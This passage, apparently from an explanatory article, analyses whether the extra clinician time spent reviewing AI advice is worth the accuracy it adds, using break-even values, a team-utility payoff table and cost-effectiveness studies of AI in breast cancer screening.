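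The break-even value of 567 seconds is very uncertain, because the three-point difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Based on the published standard errors, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 points in favour of AI-before to 8.5 points in favour of AI-after. At 8.5 points, the break-even value would be 200 seconds. If the true difference were zero or favoured AI-before, AI-after would be slower without being more accurate, and no value of V could justify it. In the second experiment, AI-after took 14 seconds longer and was 2 points more accurate, which gives a break-even value of 700 seconds, with similar uncertainty.

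A ratio is unstable when its denominator could be zero, so it is often clearer to choose a value for V and calculate the net gain. If a correct decision is worth 1,000 seconds, AI-after gains accuracy worth 30 seconds but takes 17 more seconds, a net gain of 13 seconds. Allowing for the uncertainty in accuracy, the net result ranges from a loss of 42 seconds to a gain of 68.

### What a second costs

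How much an extra second matters depends on what the person would otherwise do with it. If patients are waiting, spending longer on one leaves less time for the next. If the list of patients is fixed and there is time to spare, the extra seconds may not matter.

| | Patients treated in a 20-minute shift | Correct decisions in the shift | Time for a list of 20 patients | Correct decisions on the list |
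|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 29 | 17 | 13 min 40 s | 11.8 |
| AI-before | 31 | 22 | 13 min | 14.4 |
| AI-after | 21 | 16 | 18 min 40 s | 15.0 |

In the 20-minute shift with a queue, AI-before is clearly best. With it, a person can get one more correct decision by spending 54 seconds on the next patients, whereas getting one by switching to AI-after takes 567 seconds. This assumes that a wrong medicine does no more harm than leaving the patient untreated.

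With a fixed list of 20 patients, all three options finish within the shift. If the remaining minutes have no other use, c is zero and the choice depends only on accuracy. AI-after is then the best option if its three-point lead is real.

Many workplaces are somewhere in between. With 25 patients, AI-after would take more than 23 minutes and overrun the shift. AI-before would take about 16 minutes, leaving enough time to use AI-after on 13 patients, ideally those for whom a second look is most likely to change the answer. Mixing the two is risky, however, because people in the same experiment who got a random mixture of kinds of help did worse under time pressure than people who always got the same kind.

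A hospital that can hire more staff can value their time at what it costs to employ them. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, put a radiologist's time at €79 an hour. They took €50,000 as a reasonable price for a quality-adjusted life year, which is a year of life in full health. At that price, a day in full health is worth €137, which pays for an hour and three quarters of a radiologist's time. The 567 seconds would cost about €12, so they would be worth paying for if a correct decision gave a patient just over two more hours of healthy life.

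The same delay can be far too long in a busy emergency room tonight but well worth accepting in next year's staffing plan. Where trained people are scarce, the value of their time depends on how many people are waiting, not on their salaries.

### When some errors are worse than others

The value rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. Where they aren't, it helps to give each kind its own cost and choose the option with the lowest total:

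cost per case = miss rate × cost of a miss + false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm + c × time

Here the rates are shares of all cases.

Weighing errors by their consequences can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (Goh, Lim and colleagues, 2026) modelled 10,000 women over 50 years. Its figures imply that two radiologists would read 95% of mammograms correctly, one radiologist with AI 96%, and AI alone 89%. But AI alone produced the most quality-adjusted life years, because it found 372 cancers, compared with 349 for the radiologist with AI. It also raised 2,871 more false alarms than the radiologist with AI, or about 125 for each extra cancer found. Leaving time and money aside, AI alone is the better choice only if the benefit of finding one more cancer outweighs the harm of about 125 false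 alarms.

In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) give a formula for team utility that includes both the harm from mistakes and the person's effort. The formula assumes that a person sees the AI's answer and either accepts it at once or solves the case alone. The table shows the payoffs.

| | Final answer is right | Final answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
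| Accept the AI's answer | 1 | −β |
| Solve the case alone | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

β is the harm of a wrong answer and λ is the cost of the time and effort of solving the case, both measured against the benefit of a right answer. If the AI's answer has a probability h of being right and the person is right with probability a, accepting is better when

h − (1 − h)β ≥ a − (1 − a)β − λ

which simplifies to

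h ≥ a − λ ÷ (1 + β)

This is the value rule with 1 + β, the gain from turning a wrong answer into a right one, in place of V, and λ in place of c × time.

If a person is always right and λ is 0.5, they should accept any AI answer that is at least 75% likely to be right when β is 1, and at least 92% likely when β is 5. The invented X-ray reader is right 80% of the time and takes 45 seconds. For this reader, the threshold is 70% if a correct reading is worth 450 seconds, and 79% if it is worth 4,500. The threshold never goes above 80%, however high the stakes. If the AI is 85% likely to be right about an X-ray, passing that X-ray to the reader wastes the reader's time and makes a wrong answer more likely.

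Bansal and colleagues also conclude that the most accurate AI may not be the best partner. If people solve the doubtful cases themselves, the AI's accuracy matters only on the cases where they accept its answer. The researchers trained models to maximise team utility instead of accuracy. On a task of predicting deaths in hospital, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 87.7% and expected utility rose from 0.69 to 0.76.

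The gain is less certain than it looks because expected utility is calculated from the model's own probabilities. When the researchers instead used the payoffs from right and wrong answers, the new model scored 0.77 and the original 0.80, and most of the other real datasets showed a similar drop. The study also had no human participants. It simulated a person who never made a mistake and always believed the AI's stated confidence. The payoff table is more useful than the training method because a hospital can fill it in with its own numbers.

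### Why the management trial has no price

In the GPT-4 management trial, doctors with the chatbot scored 6.5 points higher and took 119 seconds longer per case, or about 18 seconds per point. The points are credit on a scoring guide, not a count of correct decisions. On the sample case worth 23 marks, 6.5% is about a mark and a half. A doctor could earn that by suggesting another reasonable test, which might change nothing for the patient, or by handling the choice about blood thinners better, which might prevent a stroke. Nobody can set V without knowing how often the extra marks come from improvements that matter to the patient.

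At the Swedish rate of €79 an hour, 119 seconds costs about €2.60, so the better answers would need to be worth more than that to the average patient to justify the time. That threshold is low if they ever change a treatment.

In a full clinic, the gain in accuracy must be much larger to justify the extra time. A doctor who takes 13.5 minutes per case instead of 11.5 sees six patients in the time it took to see seven. Seven cases at the unaided average of 35.7% total 250 points, and six at 42.2% total 253. The two are nearly equal on this measure, so the choice depends on whether the seventh patient can safely wait.

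### How much time AI frees

When AI saves time, the size of the saving needs the same care. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, calculated how much time Norway's breast screening programme would save by replacing one of the two radiologists who read each woman's mammograms with AI. The programme screened about 247,000 women in 2024. At one minute per reading, the readings took 6.5 person-years, and AI would cut that to 3.3.

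Screen reading is only 9% of the work that radiologists do at the 16 breast centres. The rest includes examining women with symptoms and following up suspicious mammograms. Halving the readings with AI would therefore free about 4.5% of radiologists' time, or roughly one day a week at an average centre.

Even this saving is probably an overestimate. The researchers rounded the reading time up to a minute to avoid underestimating the work, but the recorded average was 41 seconds, which would make the saving about 3%.

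A small rise in the number of women recalled for further tests could cancel the time saved. Each recall takes about an hour of a radiologist's time, the same as 60 readings. Hovda and colleagues calculate that if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take 4.6 person-years, more than AI had saved. From their figures, the break-even recall rate is about 4.8%.

Extra discussion could do the same. In Norway, two or three radiologists meet to discuss any mammogram that either reader finds suspicious, and the researchers allow 12.5 minutes of radiologists' time for each. In the simulation by Sharma and colleagues, replacing a reader with AI raised the share of mammograms going to arbitration by 9 percentage points. A rise of that size in Norway would take about 3.7 person-years of radiologists' time.

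Hovda and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of AI in screening may be finding more cancers. They don't expect recalls to reach 5.5%, because trials so far have found little or no increase.

### Leaving the decision to the AI

A full comparison also includes the AI working alone. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, including it changes the result, because the simulated AI averaged 70% accuracy and took none of the participants' time.

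| | Accuracy | Seconds | Break-even value against AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 70% | 0 | – |
| AI-before | 72% | 39 | 1,950 seconds |
| AI-after | 75% | 56 | 1,120 seconds |

AI-before is now never the best choice, which health economists call extended dominance. Moving from AI alone to AI-before takes 1,950 seconds per additional correct decision, while moving from AI-before to AI-after takes only 567, so anyone willing to take the first step would also take the second. AI alone is best if a correct decision is worth less than 1,120 seconds, and AI-after is best if it is worth more. The ranking is again fragile, because the two-point gap between AI-before and AI alone could easily be due to chance.

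It is worth checking whether a person adds any accuracy before spending their time on a decision. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI did better than either alone when people were stronger than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). In the second case, involving a person takes time and makes the decisions worse.

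### Three studies of breast screening

Several recent cost-effectiveness studies have directly included the cost of human reading time, and their results differ. Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, simulated Britain's screening programme using accuracy figures from a large Swedish trial. The table shows the lifetime results per woman invited, compared with the current system of two readers.

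| | QALYs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | +0.00009 | −£160 |
| One reader and AI | +0.00019 | −£31 |
| Two readers (current) | 0 | 0 |
| Two readers and AI | +0.00023 | +£73 |

One reader with AI is both cheaper and better than the current system. Hill and Roadevin report that adding AI to two readers costs £317,423 per QALY, but that figure is relative to the current system. Compared with one reader with AI, the next best option, it costs roughly £2.6 million per QALY.

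Keeping one reader alongside the AI costs £128 more per woman than using AI alone and adds 0.0001 QALYs. That is about £1.3 million per QALY, compared with the British threshold of £20,000. The health estimate for AI alone is very uncertain, and AI alone could be worse than the current system. But even the bottom of its range, a loss of 0.00077 QALYs, is worth £15 at that threshold, much less than the £160 saved.

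By contrast, the Swedish study by Lyth and colleagues suggests that the radiologists' time is worth the cost. In the main scenario, AI sorts the mammograms, one radiologist reads the 70% with the lowest risk scores, and two read the rest. The alternative left the low-risk 70% to AI alone and gave the rest to a single reader. Per 1,000 women, it saved about €30,000 in screening costs but lost 5.6 QALYs compared with the main scenario. The extra readings by radiologists therefore cost about €5,300 per QALY, which is very good value.

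One reason for the disagreement is that the studies price a reading differently. Hill and Roadevin put the staff cost at £25.11, while Lyth and colleagues use €2.70, based on 29 readings an hour. The British figure includes costs such as temporary staff and regional pay, but it would pay for more than 20 minutes of a Swedish radiologist's time, and a reading takes a minute or two. At the Swedish price, two readings would cost less than the £5.91 per mammogram that Hill and Roadevin allow for AI, and replacing both readers with AI would save almost nothing on reading. In the Swedish study, AI saved €20,703 of reading time per 1,000 women, and its licence cost €20,840.

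The larger reason is the value of finding cancers early. Compared with two readers, AI support gained 10.8 QALYs per 1,000 women in the Swedish model, while one reader with AI gained about 0.2 in the British model. The programmes differ, but not enough to explain a more than fiftyfold gap.

The Swedish figure is probably too high. Lyth and colleagues assumed that every extra cancer found at screening would otherwise have appeared between screenings, which roughly halves these "interval" cancers in their model. In the final results of the MASAI trial, the rate was only 12% lower with AI, at 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it (HealthDay, 2026). The benefit isn't limited to interval cancers, though, because some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, when they would have been harder to treat. Even if the true benefit were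 a fifth of the model's, keeping the radiologists would cost about €27,000 per QALY, still below the Swedish study's limit.

In the Singapore model, AI alone was the more expensive option because of its false alarms. The researchers report that it costs 18,743 Singapore dollars per QALY compared with two radiologists. However, one radiologist with AI dominates two radiologists, and compared with that option AI alone costs about 29,700 dollars per QALY. This is below the study's threshold of 50,000, so the value rule favours AI alone. The researchers still recommend keeping a radiologist because of the false alarms, the ethical and legal problems of automated decisions, and surveys in which the public preferred AI as an assistant.

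### Paying for a person

These models leave out some reasons to spend human time on decisions. Each uses a fixed number for the AI's accuracy, but a software update or a change in the patients could lower it without anyone noticing. Bansal and colleagues warn that accepting every confident answer can be dangerous for this reason, and that people who do so remain responsible for the results. The law may also require human involvement. Hovda and colleagues read the European Union's AI Act as requiring human oversight of AI decisions in health care, though they note that "oversight" still needs defining.

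A person who agrees with nearly everything the AI suggests takes time and offers little protection. Skilled people may also be in short supply. Hill and Roadevin cite a 29% shortfall of consultant radiologists in Britain, and radiologists who spend less time reading routine mammograms could spend more time assessing women who may have cancer. The time needed for a small gain in accuracy on one task can sometimes help patients more elsewhere.

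Hospitals can make this choice separately for each case. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, built a system that decides for each case whether to ask a person. It adds a penalty to every case it passes to a person and picks the option with the lowest expected total of errors and penalties. It also chooses how to present the AI's output, because that affects the person's answer. The penalty can change from day to day without retraining, for example when a specialist is busy. In tests on three datasets, including recorded interactions between radiologists and AI, the system did as well as or better than the comparison methods.

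This still requires someone to quantify the harm of a mistake. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) starts instead from an acceptable error rate. The method uses experts' ratings of past AI answers to find how many answers the AI can release without exceeding that rate, and sends the rest to experts. This suits an organisation that can agree on how many errors it will tolerate but not on how much harm each one does.
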